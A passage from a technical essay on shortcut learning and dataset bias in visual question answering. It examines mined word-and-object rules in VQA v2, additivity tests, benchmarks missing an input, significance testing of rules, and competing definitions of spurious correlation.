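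Agreement with a question-only model is a poor substitute for either comparison. For the rule {picture, where, beachⱽ, peopleⱽ} → beach, Dancette and colleagues found that a question-only model gave the same answer as the rule on nine of the ten validation examples the rule matched. This could mean that the picture is redundant, or that the model answers "beach" whenever someone asks where a picture was taken and is right when the picture happens to show a beach. The confidence of {picture, where} → beach, measured over all pictures, would distinguish these cases.

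### Adding two clues or combining them

Even when a rule needs both the words and the object, a model may only have to score the answers separately from the question and the picture, then add the scores. "What sport" raises the scores of all sports and a racket raises the score of "tennis", so "tennis" has the highest total. If the question asks for the color of the grass, the question can raise the scores of color words so much that the racket doesn't change the answer.

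Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model additive if its scores for a text *t* and an image *v* have the form

$$f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)$$

and interactive if they can't be split up in this way. An additive model is just a question-only model and an image-only model whose scores someone has added together.

Some questions are beyond any additive model. Take "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a cat?", and two pictures, one with only a dog and one with only a cat. Let *u* be how far each question favors "yes" over "no", and *w* how far each picture does. The correct answers require

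$$u_{\text{dog}} + w_{\text{dog}} > 0, \qquad u_{\text{cat}} + w_{\text{cat}} > 0$$

$$u_{\text{dog}} + w_{\text{cat}} < 0, \qquad u_{\text{cat}} + w_{\text{dog}} < 0$$

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the sum of all four numbers is positive, but adding the two in the second line shows that it is negative. No choice of numbers satisfies both conditions, so an additive model gets at most three of the four cases right. By contrast, the rules {dog, dogⱽ} → yes and {cat, catⱽ} → yes, with "no" as the answer when neither applies, get all four right.

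A multimodal shortcut therefore doesn't need a true interaction, at least if only the final answers matter. A model might still use one where addition would do, and its accuracy won't reveal that. Hessel and Lee designed a test for this, the empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP). It takes a trained model and computes the additive scores closest to the model's own:

1. Run the model on every combination of the *N* questions and *N* images in a test sample, including mismatched ones.
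2. For each question, average the scores over all images. This gives the question's own contribution.
3. For each image, average the scores over all questions, which gives the image's contribution.
4. For each original pair, add the two contributions and subtract the average over all *N*² combinations.

In symbols, the new score of pair *i* is

$$\hat{f}(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

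Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive scores are closer to the model's scores in total squared distance over all the combinations. If the model's accuracy drops when these additive scores replace its own, the interactions were improving its accuracy.

A made-up model shows what the procedure does to the racket rule. It gives 4 points to "tennis" only if the question is about sport and the picture has a racket, and 4 points to "baseball" only if the question is about sport and the picture has a bat. If the question is about the color of the grass, it gives 4 points to "green" whether the picture has a racket or a bat.

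| Question and picture | Original scores: tennis / baseball / green | After projection: tennis / baseball / green |
|---|---|---|
| Sport, racket | 4 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Sport, bat | 0 / 4 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 0 |
| Grass, racket | 0 / 0 / 4 | 1 / −1 / 4 |
| Grass, bat | 0 / 0 / 4 | −1 / 1 / 4 |

The original scores contain an interaction, since a racket helps "tennis" only when the question is about sport. The projection removes this interaction, so a racket now adds two points to "tennis" for either question, but all four answers stay the same. For the dog and cat questions, by contrast, if the right answer scores one point higher each time, every average is zero and the projected scores for "yes" and "no" are tied.

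Hessel and Lee first checked the method on artificial data that no additive model can solve. Projection lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On VQA v2, it lowered LXMERT's average accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% across 15 random samples of 500 questions each. Giving the same answer to every question scored 23.4%, and question-only models in other work had reached about 44.3% on the full test set.

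The loss of 30 points is good evidence that LXMERT combines the question and the image rather than just adding up two separate guesses. Such a loss wasn't inevitable, since Hessel and Lee found that on seven classification tasks with images and text, mostly from social media, removing the interactions between the two often reduced powerful models' performance little or not at all.

An additive model could score higher than the projection's 40.5%, however. A question-only model is additive, with an image contribution of zero, and it seems to do slightly better. The projection matches LXMERT's scores as closely as an additive model can, rather than maximizing accuracy, and those scores include ones for mismatched pairs, such as a question about a banana with a picture of a ski slope.

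The result also does not show whether LXMERT uses shortcuts or a sound method. LXMERT would lose accuracy under projection if it checked whether the animal named in the question was in the picture, which is the right way to answer "Is there a dog?" It would also lose accuracy if it had learned many crude rules that conflict when their parts are added up.

### Current benchmarks with one input missing

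Language priors didn't disappear with VQA v2, and current models also get them from pretraining. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish knowledge that a language model acquired in pretraining from statistical patterns in a benchmark's questions and answers. From pretraining, a model can estimate the height of a refrigerator without seeing it, because refrigerators don't vary much in height. It can also learn that "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos.

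On MMMU, which requires a lot of subject knowledge, the 2024 model GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Newer models may well do better, since Brown and colleagues found that scores without the image rose with the size of the language model. Reshuffling the training answers, as in VQA-CP, would not prevent this, because the knowledge doesn't come from the benchmark.

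To find the statistical patterns, they split each test set into five parts, trained a language model (Qwen2-7B) on the text and correct answers of four parts, and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until every question had been held out once. The model never received an image. This training raised its score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench. Its score on MMMU barely changed, which suggests that success without the image there comes mostly from prior knowledge. In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of 42.

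These gains show what is possible on a benchmark, since a model normally can't train on the test answers. But Brown and colleagues also trained a video model on 10,000 separate questions made from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it, so most of the apparent progress in spatial reasoning didn't require the video.

In multiple-choice tests, a model can also answer without seeing the question if only one option fits the image. Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave vision-language models the image or video and the answer options but left out the question. Across six benchmarks, the models averaged 51.57% without the question and 61.11% with it. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, reached 42.1% by picking the option most similar to the image.

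This is similar to the frisbee rule but much more effective, because the answer options supply some of the information that the question would. It isn't a multimodal shortcut in the sense that the racket rule is, because it doesn't use any words from the question.

The paper reports that for 78.60% of the questions in MMStar, at least one of five models chose correctly without the question, but five models guessing independently among four options would do so for about 76% of questions. The averages are stronger evidence, and so are the results after Zhang and colleagues replaced the wrong options with ones that fit the picture. On NExT-QA, a video benchmark with five options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy without the question dropped from 62.31% to 25.58%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. With the question, it dropped from 79.56% to 50.36%, though some of that loss may come from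 new options that are themselves defensible answers.

Neither kind of test would catch a model that relied on the racket rule. Such a model would need the picture to check for a racket, and the question or a list of options to determine whether to name the sport, the color of the court or the number of players. Its accuracy would therefore fall in both tests, as would that of a model that correctly interpreted the question and found the answer in the picture.

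## Why such rules are common: support and confidence in benchmark data

Dancette and colleagues mined about 1.12 million rules from roughly 413,000 training examples. About 50,000 of the rules use only words, 77,000 only objects, and around 1 million both. The most confident rule matching each example contained both a word and an object 91.8% of the time.

VQA v2 contains many regularities of this kind, but these numbers also depend on the thresholds and on what counts as a separate rule.

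### What the thresholds let through

Dancette and colleagues kept a rule only if it was right on at least about eight training examples and at least 30% of the examples it matched. They chose these thresholds by trying several combinations, turning each resulting set of rules into a classifier, and picking the combination that scored best on the validation set. They do not report the other combinations' scores, so it is unclear how much the choice matters.

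A higher minimum support removes rules about rarer combinations. A minimum of 100 would keep the tennis rule but remove {sport, this, what, skateboardⱽ} → skateboarding, which has a reported training support of 53. A minimum of two would let in any coincidence that happened twice. A higher minimum confidence removes unreliable rules but leaves more questions without any rule. At the chosen setting, only 3,375 of the 214,354 validation questions match no rule, including "What website copyrighted the picture?"

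Choosing thresholds by accuracy probably favors low ones. The classifier answers "yes" when no rule matches, which is useless for a question that starts with "what", so even a rule that is right a third of the time is an improvement. The chosen setting therefore gives good coverage but doesn't ensure that each rule is reliable.

The 30% minimum confidence is also much easier to reach for some questions than for others. A question about a sport has dozens of possible answers, so a rule that is right 30% of the time uses a real clue. When the words in an antecedent occur almost only in yes-or-no questions, either "yes" or "no" must be right about half the time or more, so the minimum removes almost nothing. Dancette and colleagues don't break down the rules by answer, but yes-or-no questions are so common that many of the rules could predict "yes" or "no".

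### Where the support comes from

A rule gains support when the same words, objects and answer occur together repeatedly. The answers in VQA make this more likely because most are single words, and a small number of them cover most of the data. If one person had written "tennis" and another "they are playing tennis", the mining program would have treated these as different answers, and fewer combinations would have reached the minimum of eight. Of the possible causes, short answers have the best evidence, although nobody seems to have mined the same questions with longer answers for comparison.

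Each photograph also counts several times, because VQA v2 has 1.1 million examples but only about 200,000 photographs, or roughly five and a half questions per photograph. A rule made up only of objects matches every question about a picture that contains them. At the minimum confidence, such a rule needs about 27 matches, which five photographs can supply. A rule like {frisbeeⱽ, treeⱽ, handⱽ, capⱽ} → yes could therefore come from a few pictures taken in parks.

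COCO photographs probably repeat some kinds of scene, which probably adds to the rules' support. The mined rules are indirect evidence of this. The three objects in {position, helmetⱽ, batⱽ, dirtⱽ} → batter all belong to a baseball scene, and those in {played, shortsⱽ, racketⱽ, legⱽ} → tennis all fit a tennis player. Objects that usually appear together can form many different antecedents for the same answer, and the detector's overlapping labels add more. But Dancette and colleagues didn't measure how often scenes repeat, and the rules don't show whether COCO is more repetitive than other collections of photographs.

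### Where the confidence comes from

A rule has high confidence if it has few exceptions. Some rules have few exceptions because they reflect how the world is. For example, people mostly use rackets to play tennis. Exceptions may also be rare because workers wrote the questions while looking at the pictures. Someone who writes "What sport is this?" under a photograph of a tennis player is probably asking about the player, not about a game in the background.

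One conjecture is that workers mostly asked about the most prominent thing in the picture, so the detected object was usually the one that mattered for the answer. The tennis rule's 98% confidence fits this explanation, but it would be just as high if photographs with a racket rarely showed a second sport. Checking which sport workers asked about in photographs that show two could distinguish these explanations.

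Simple questions may be another cause. Ma and colleagues say that the simple questions in TDIUC, a dataset that sorts questions from several earlier collections into 12 types, worsen models' reliance on statistical patterns. They expect less of this in GQA, whose more complex questions come from detailed descriptions of each picture's objects and their relations. This is plausible, because a few unordered words capture most of the meaning of "What sport is this?" but much less of the meaning of a question that involves several objects. However, Ma and colleagues don't test this explanation by varying the complexity of the questions.

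The second pictures in VQA v2 should have lowered the confidence of many rules, and Dancette and colleagues give this as the reason they found fewer rules at higher confidence levels. When they repeated the analysis on the first version of VQA, their rule-based classifier scored 44.71%, about 2.5 points above its 42.26% on VQA v2. A question-only model dropped by about five points between the versions, from 49.20% to 44.12%. Its larger drop would be expected if the second pictures weakened language priors more than rules with objects, but the two versions also differ in size, so balancing may not explain the whole difference.

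### Whether the rules hold on new questions

A rule could fit the training examples and fail on new ones. To check this, Dancette and colleagues applied the mined rules to the validation set, which has different photographs, and plotted how many rules fell into each range of confidence. Confidence was slightly lower overall than in training, but many rules stayed above 30%, and more rules fell between 90% and 100% than in training.

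Rules with fewer matches get more perfect scores and more very low ones by chance, so the increase at the top doesn't mean that the rules became more reliable. The validation set is about half the size of the training set, so a rule with ten training matches has about five validation matches. If such a rule is right 80% of the time in the long run, it has an 11% chance of getting all ten right and a 33% chance of getting all five right. A plot that counts every rule once, however few matches it has, can't separate this effect from real reliability.

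The figures for individual rules are easier to interpret. Dancette and colleagues list 11 rules that always gave the same answer as UpDown and ViLBERT. They did not choose these rules for their performance on new questions, but the rules aren't a random sample. Eight of them had lower confidence in validation and three had higher. The table shows six of the 11.

| Rule | Confidence in training | Confidence in validation | Validation matches |
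|---|---|---|---|
| {doing, manⱽ, surfboardⱽ, handⱽ} → surfing | 86.6% | 87.3% | 55 |
| {sport, this, what, skateboardⱽ} → skateboarding | 98.2% | 87.1% | 31 |
| {playing, they, what, controllerⱽ} → wii | 100.0% | 88.9% | 9 |
| {position, helmetⱽ, batⱽ, dirtⱽ} → batter | 61.8% | 71.4% | 7 |
| {eating, what, pizzaⱽ, armⱽ} → pizza | 81.5% | 66.7% | 6 |
| {holding, this, what, racketⱽ} → tennis racket | 75.0% | 33.3% | 3 |

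The surfing rule clearly carries over. The tennis racket rule was right once and wrong twice, which reveals very little about it.

### A classifier made of rules

The classifier measures the rules' combined performance. For each training example, Dancette and colleagues kept the rule with the highest confidence among those that gave the correct answer. Many examples shared a rule, so this left 115,718 different rules, about a tenth of the full list.

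To answer a new question, the classifier finds every matching rule, adds up the confidences of the rules for each answer, and chooses the answer with the highest total. Suppose a question matches one rule for "tennis" with a confidence of 0.98 and two rules for "soccer" with confidences of 0.60 and 0.50. The classifier chooses "soccer" because its total is 1.10. Several weak rules can therefore outweigh a strong one, even if they overlap so much that they provide only one piece of evidence.

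The classifier scored 42.26% on the validation set, far above an image-only model and close to the question-only model's 44.12%. When Dancette and colleagues mined the rules again with COCO's object annotations instead of the detector's labels, the classifier scored 42.14%, so the result doesn't depend on the detector's mistakes.

At least one mined rule gave the correct answer for 147,681 validation questions, or 69%. On those questions the classifier scored 61.13%, so in many cases a correct rule was available but another answer had a higher total. The 69% overstates how well the rules predict answers, because a question can match many rules with different answers and is counted if any one of them is right.

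This result uses the same validation set to choose the thresholds and to measure the final accuracy, which makes the best setting look a little better than it is. But with more than 214,000 questions, random variation in the score is only around a tenth of a percentage point, so trying a few dozen settings can't have raised the accuracy by much.

### What the 90% figure counts

About 90% of the rules contain both words and objects. For several reasons, the number of rules doesn't measure the amount of bias, so this figure doesn't show that about 90% of the bias in VQA v2 is multimodal. Dancette and colleagues make the weaker claim that earlier work on question-based biases addressed only one part of the problem.

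One is simply the number of possible combinations. Take a question with six different words and a picture with ten different detected objects, and count the possible antecedents with up to four conditions:

| Antecedent | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 56 | 2% |
| Objects only | 385 | 15% |
| Words and objects | 2,075 | 82% |

If each of these combinations were equally likely to become a rule, about 82% of the rules would be multimodal, regardless of the answers. The share would be 85% with five objects and 65% with twenty. One should therefore expect the format to produce a large majority of multimodal rules, even if objects contribute little to predicting the answers.

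Overlapping rules raise the count further, and Dancette and colleagues give this as the main reason for the large total. For example, their list counts {animals, what, giraffeⱽ} and {animals, these, what, giraffeⱽ} as separate rules. Choosing one rule per training example removes much but not all of the overlap. The 115,718 remaining rules cover at most 413,000 examples, fewer than four each on average, but each rule has to be right on about eight, so some examples must be covered by more than one rule.

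This kind of duplication can also make a language prior look multimodal. *A tutorial on statistically sound pattern discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2018) explains that a rule with extra conditions keeps the association of the shorter rule unless the new conditions reverse it. If a group of genes causes a disease, a search will also find many rules that combine those genes with irrelevant ones. A doctor who relied on such a rule might offer preventive care only to patients who also have the irrelevant gene.

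In VQA v2, the question words "what", "color" and "snow" already predict the answer "white". Pictures of snow often contain skis, mountains and trees, so the same association can also appear as {what, color, snow, mountainⱽ} → white and in many similar rules. Each would count as multimodal, even though the image content would add almost no information about the answer.

The 91.8% figure avoids part of this problem because it counts each example once. However, it depends only on which matching rule has the highest confidence, not on how large its lead is. In the invented banana data, the rule with the object beats the words alone by only two points, but an example it matches would still count as multimodal. There are also many more rules with objects than without, and the highest of many uncertain estimates is often too high by chance.

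### Rules that arise by chance

Suppose "yes" is correct for half of the questions with certain words, and an irrelevant object appears in the pictures for 12 of them. The probability that "yes" is right at least nine times out of 12 is

$$\frac{\binom{12}{9} + \binom{12}{10} + \binom{12}{11} + \binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}} = \frac{299}{4096} \approx 7.3\%$$

Nine correct answers meet the minimum support, and a confidence of at least 75% is well above the 50% confidence from the question words alone. The rule would pass all the filters even though the object is irrelevant.

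A 7.3% risk may seem acceptable for one rule, but the search covers a huge number of them. Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, gives the general formula. If each of *n* independent patterns has a probability *κ* of passing by chance, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - \kappa)^n$$

If each irrelevant object independently has a 7.3% risk of producing a false rule, the chance of at least one false rule is 53% with ten such objects and 90% with thirty. With 1,000, one would expect about 73 false rules.

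The filter that removes a longer rule if a shorter one has higher confidence offers only limited protection against irrelevant conditions. Webb (2006), in *Discovering significant rules*, points out that adding an irrelevant condition is about as likely to raise a rule's confidence as to lower it, because the condition selects a slightly different sample. Almost half of the rules with an irrelevant condition may therefore pass a filter that accepts any improvement. A higher minimum improvement would remove more of them, but also many real rules.

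Webb tested how serious this can be by generating 100 random datasets, each with 10,000 records and 100 unrelated variables, so every rule in them was false. The search program could return up to 1,000 rules, and it found 1,000 in every dataset, even when a rule had to improve on all shorter versions or pass an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. The false rules were right on an average of 950 records, so high support did not prevent them. Their average confidence was only 54%, though, compared with 50% for guessing.

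### Testing whether an object adds anything

Hämäläinen and Webb describe a test for this problem, Fisher's exact test. It asks how often an irrelevant condition would do as well as the one in the rule. In the banana data, "yellow" is correct for 160 of 200 questions, and the detector finds a banana in 150 of them. If the detections had nothing to do with the answer, these 150 would be like a random draw from the 200. The probability of getting at least 123 with the answer "yellow" is

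$$p = \sum_{k=123}^{150} \frac{\binom{160}{k}\binom{40}{150-k}}{\binom{200}{150}} \approx 15\%$$

The test therefore gives little reason to think that the object matters. For the invented tennis data, the probability is practically zero.

Testing so many rules also requires a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. Webb also recommends searching for rules in one part of the data and testing them in another, so that the correction depends on how many rules the search found, not on how many it could have found. The training and validation sets of VQA v2 would suit this approach.

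For 1.12 million rules, the corrected limit would be about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the question words alone are right half the time, a rule that adds an object and has 25 validation matches would have to be right on all of them to pass. Many real rules have too few matches for that. A less strict option is to control the expected share of accepted rules that are false, which Hämäläinen and Webb say researchers often prefer for exploratory work. Dancette and colleagues report neither kind of test.

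### How far the results answer the objection

Webb's random data are an extreme case. He notes evidence that minimum support and confidence can work well on sparse data, where each record contains only a few of the many possible items, as with supermarket purchases. VQA v2 is sparse because each example has only a few of the roughly 17,600 possible words, objects and answers. A large number of rules also isn't suspicious in itself. In data on clicks in an online shop, Webb found more than a million rules that passed a strictly corrected test.

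In one search of an insurance dataset, Webb found more than 100,000 rules that were not simple duplicates, but only 78 passed under the most powerful of his corrected methods. With other search settings, more than 155,000 rules from the same dataset passed. The number of false rules therefore depends heavily on both the search and the data, so results from other datasets can't show how many of the 1.12 million rules are real.

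The results on the validation set are stronger evidence that VQA v2 contains real patterns. If the rules were mostly coincidences, the classifier would not reach 42.26% on new photographs. But this does not show that the objects in the rules matter. If the mountain in {what, color, snow, mountainⱽ} → white is irrelevant, the rule's confidence on new questions would fall to that of {what, color, snow} → white, which is still high. A classifier full of such rules would do well on new data with no real help from the picture.

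For some rules, the object clearly matters. The rule {sport, this, what, skateboardⱽ} → skateboarding was right on 27 of its 31 validation matches, while the question-only model never gave that answer for them and mostly answered "baseball". The surfing rule was right on 48 of 55 matches, while the question-only model answered "surfing" for only 13 of them. The classifier's advantage over the question-only model on VQA-CP also suggests that some of the rules contain information from the image.

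These results support the claim that VQA v2 has many predictive patterns combining words and objects, and that some of them are strong and hold on new photographs. They don't support 90%, or any other figure, for the multimodal share of the bias.

A classifier built only from rules that contain no objects would help estimate that share, but Dancette and colleagues do not report one. The further it scored below 42.26%, the more the objects in the rules would be contributing to the overall score. The question-only model's 44.12% is not a substitute, because a neural network can use word order and longer phrases that the rules leave out.

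## When a predictive rule is a shortcut and when it is knowledge

People asked "What sport is this?" about a photograph of a player holding a racket will also say "tennis" without checking the lines on the court. They are relying on a fact about the world, and a model that didn't make this inference would be worse at answering questions. So the racket rule isn't obviously a defect, even though it gives the wrong answer about the soccer field in the background.

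Researchers have judged whether a predictive rule is a shortcut by its form, by whether it fails on different data, and by whether the object in the rule makes the answer true. Some ordinary rules are shortcuts by one of these criteria but not by another.

### Form, failure and cause

Dancette and colleagues call their mined rules shortcuts "by construction", because the rules omit word order and the positions and relations of the objects. This criterion, based on a rule's form, is easy to apply, but every rule that their program can produce meets it, so it can't separate the good rules from the bad ones.

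Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fails on data unlike the training data, so whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on which data someone chooses. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that researchers rarely specify which data they mean. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so no rule could work on all of them. Even "natural" variation could mean photographs from another city or another continent.

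The causal criterion comes from statistics, where a correlation is spurious if it arises by coincidence or from a third factor that affects both variables. In VQA, one can ask whether altering only the object would change the correct answer. For example, a cow is still a cow if the grass under it is yellow instead of green, so green grass isn't what makes "cow" the correct answer.

Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine learning papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition of spurious correlation, while 126 appealed to generalization. Another 53 expected models to use the correlations a person would use. The link between rackets and tennis seems to meet that standard.

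### Looking for the dog

The invented rule {is, there, dog, dogⱽ} → yes is the right way to answer "Is there a dog?" Removing the dog from the picture would change the correct answer to "no", so the rule isn't a shortcut by cause. It would also keep working on new photographs, as long as the detector still recognized dogs. By form, however, it is as much a shortcut as any other rule.

That verdict is more reasonable than it looks, because the rule also matches "Is there a dog on the sofa?" when the only dog is on the floor, and "Is there a cat behind the dog?" when there is no cat. The rule is therefore a sound method for questions that only ask whether a dog is present, but a shortcut for the others. Suppose 90% of the matching questions are of the first kind and "yes" is correct for half of the rest. The rule's confidence is then 95%. If only 20% are of the first kind, the same rule's confidence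 drops to 60%.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe this difference with two probabilities. For a feature *xᵢ* and a label *y*, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are

$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\ Y = y\big)$$

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

where *Y*(…) is the label an example would have after the change in brackets. PN measures how often replacing the feature would change the label, and PS how often adding it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient.

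A dog in the picture is necessary for answering "yes" to both "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a dog on the sofa?", but it is sufficient only for the first. Joshi and colleagues argue that a model should depend on a necessary feature, and that doing so is a fault only when the model ignores the other features it needs. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is the probability of sufficiency, but admit that this may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any feature.

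### Rules with 100% confidence

Dancette and colleagues allow that a rule with 100% confidence could be correct rather than a shortcut. They don't pursue the question because such a rule has no counterexamples to test with. But allowing this exception is hard to reconcile with their criterion for shortcuts, which depends on a rule's form and not on its confidence.

A perfect training record is also weak evidence. Three of the 11 rules listed as agreeing closely with models' answers had a training confidence of 100%, and each got one validation question wrong. Even a rule that is right only 69% of the time in the long run has about a 5% chance of getting eight out of eight training examples right, and eight is roughly the minimum support.

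One of the three is {playing, they, what, controllerⱽ} → wii. Dancette and colleagues still call it a shortcut because it could fail on different data, such as pictures with other controllers. It is also a shortcut by the causal criterion, because the answer would change if the players had a different console, even with a controller still in the picture.

By contrast, another invented rule, {is, there, animal, dogⱽ} → yes, can't fail on "Is there an animal?" as long as the detector is right, because dogs are animals. Both rules could have a training confidence of 100%, so confidence alone isn't enough to tell which one expresses knowledge.

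### Rackets and tennis

The racket rule would probably work well on tennis photographs from another country. It would fail on photographs of badminton or squash if the detector labelled those rackets "racket" too. Both collections differ from VQA v2, so whether the rule is a shortcut under the criterion of failure depends on which collection is used to test it.

The racket usually doesn't cause the answer to be true. The game explains both the racket and the answer. A soccer game is still soccer if someone leaves a racket beside the field. If someone edits the racket out of a picture of a player on a tennis court, most people would still say "tennis".

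Bell and Wang give a similar example. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between brightness and tides is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough to help predict the tides. The racket is useful evidence in the same way. A criterion that excluded all non-causal links would exclude a lot of ordinary knowledge.

It matters more how the link is used when other evidence conflicts with it. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but that missing context affects people's judgments much less than a network's. A person can likewise start from "tennis" and abandon it on hearing "in the background". The mined rule cannot do this, but a trained model might, so learning that rackets go with tennis isn't a fault in itself.

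In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) defend such links as fallbacks when context is missing. A system asked who the president of the United States is should normally name the current one, but a question about the first season of *The West Wing* needs a different answer. In VQA, a close-up of a hand and a racket might justify the same kind of fallback. Schwartz and Stanovsky also want models to recognize when the context is insufficient and then abstain or ask for more information.

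### Giraffes and four legs

The link between giraffes and four legs is stronger than the one between rackets and tennis. The invented rule {how, many, legs, giraffeⱽ} → 4 is a dataset version of a pattern that Manjunatha and colleagues found in a model's answers. If a picture shows a giraffe with one leg hidden behind a tree, answering "How many legs can you see?" requires counting, and the answer is three. A model that only counted would get "How many legs does this giraffe have?" wrong, because that question requires knowing that giraffes have four legs.

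In causal terms, the number of legs on this particular animal makes the answer to the second question true, and its species only explains why the number is almost always four. The rule would therefore hardly ever fail on ordinary photographs of whole giraffes, but editing an image can change the number of legs without changing the species. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used generated pictures of 91 well-known animals (23 birds and 68 mammals), each with one extra leg, to test whether models count or rely on prior knowledge. The test assumes that counting is the intended solution, which is reasonable when the extra leg is in plain view.

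| Rule | By form | By failure on different data | By cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| {is, there, dog, dogⱽ} → yes | Shortcut | Only for questions that ask more than whether there is a dog | Not for "Is there a dog?" |
| {playing, they, what, controllerⱽ} → wii | Shortcut | Shortcut if the pictures show other consoles | Shortcut |
| {what, sport, racketⱽ} → tennis | Shortcut | Shortcut if the pictures show other racket sports or a second game | Usually a shortcut |
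| {how, many, legs, giraffeⱽ} → 4 | Shortcut | Shortcut if legs are hidden and the question is about visible ones, or if the picture is altered | Shortcut if the question is about this animal |

Failure is the most useful of the three criteria here, provided it applies to a model's use of a rule and not to the rule alone. A model uses the racket rule as a shortcut if it keeps answering "tennis" when the question or the rest of the picture makes another answer correct.

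### What a counterexample proves

A genuine counterexample proves that a rule is sometimes wrong, and it shows the kind of question on which the rule would fail more often if such questions were common. The rule can still be a good guide, as the racket rule is wrong on only about 1% of its validation matches. A counterexample from the validation set is not in itself an out-of-distribution failure, because the validation questions follow the same statistics as the training questions.

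The pink snow suit is a counterexample to the rule {what, color, is, snow} → white, and the man in a basketball outfit is a counterexample to a rule about sport. Both rules fail because of what their form leaves out, and these failures are the best support for treating a rule's form as a warning sign.

The scooter that the detector labelled a skateboard, by contrast, is evidence against the detector, not against the rule's performance on real skateboards. The scooter and the basketball outfit are counterexamples to the same rule, apparently {sport, this, what, skateboardⱽ} → skateboarding, the only rule in the list that contains a skateboard. Without the scooter, that rule would be right on 27 of 30 validation matches (90%) instead of 27 of 31 (87%).

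Detector errors probably don't account for most counterexamples. When Dancette and colleagues used COCO's object annotations instead of detected labels, the number of validation questions that every matching rule got wrong rose slightly, from 63,298 to 63,925. But the comparison is loose because they also had to mine a new set of rules.

Other apparent counterexamples come from the annotations. Mining accepts only the most common answer, so if most people wrote "racket" and a rule predicted "tennis racket", the question would count against the rule although both answers are right. *Visual Question* (2016) lists mistakes, ambiguous questions and pictures, synonyms and different levels of detail among the reasons people disagree. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (2019) includes cases where the picture doesn't contain the answer and some people guess. According to *Why Did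 the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022), ambiguity in VQA comes more often from the wording of the question than from the annotators' background knowledge.

Dancette and colleagues checked counterexamples by hand and report that only a minority had wrong or ambiguous annotations. They give no figure, so the share could be 5% or 45%. The exact share matters most for the most reliable rules. If 1% of the annotations were wrong, a rule that never failed would still have a confidence of about 99%, much like the racket rule. Only inspecting individual questions, such as the one about the soccer field, can show that a rule's exceptions are real.

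Even a genuine counterexample may be hard for reasons unrelated to the rule. Joshi and colleagues found this when they studied how well RoBERTa-large, a text model, judged whether one sentence followed from another. They looked at pairs in which the second sentence shared most of its words with the first but didn't follow from it. The model got 93.6% of such pairs right in MNLI, the dataset it was trained on, but only 56.2% in HANS, a set written to expose reliance on shared words. Many HANS pairs also required understanding grammar that was rare in MNLI, which partly explained the low score.

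### Whether every single clue is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much stricter view. They argue that in a task requiring full language understanding, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means

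$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

for every feature *xᵢ*. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually appears in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also follow a negation or be sarcastic, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful for classifying reviews accurately, but object to it when the aim is to test understanding. Similarly, a program that sorts sports photographs should use rackets as a cue, but a benchmark shouldn't count a model as understanding a question when a racket was enough to answer it.

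They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose the people collecting it start from balanced examples, but discard those with feature *xᵢ* and the label 0 with probability *rᵢ*. Among the remaining examples with the feature, the share with the label 1 is

$$p(y = 1 \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2 - r_i}$$

If they discard half of these examples, the share rises from 50% to 67%. In the original VQA data, 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes". To reach that share, they would have to discard about 98% of the cases where the answer is "no". Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

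The principle doesn't transfer well to open-ended VQA. The word "color" makes "tennis" an unlikely answer because of what the question means, regardless of the question writers' habits. A dataset in which "color" was uncorrelated with the answer would contain many nonsensical question-answer pairs. At most, the principle could apply within one type of question, such as yes-or-no questions.

### The reply from causal models

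In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies that correlations with single words are not all alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in "the pizza was amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually doesn't change the label, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Eisenstein calls a label counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature never affects the label.

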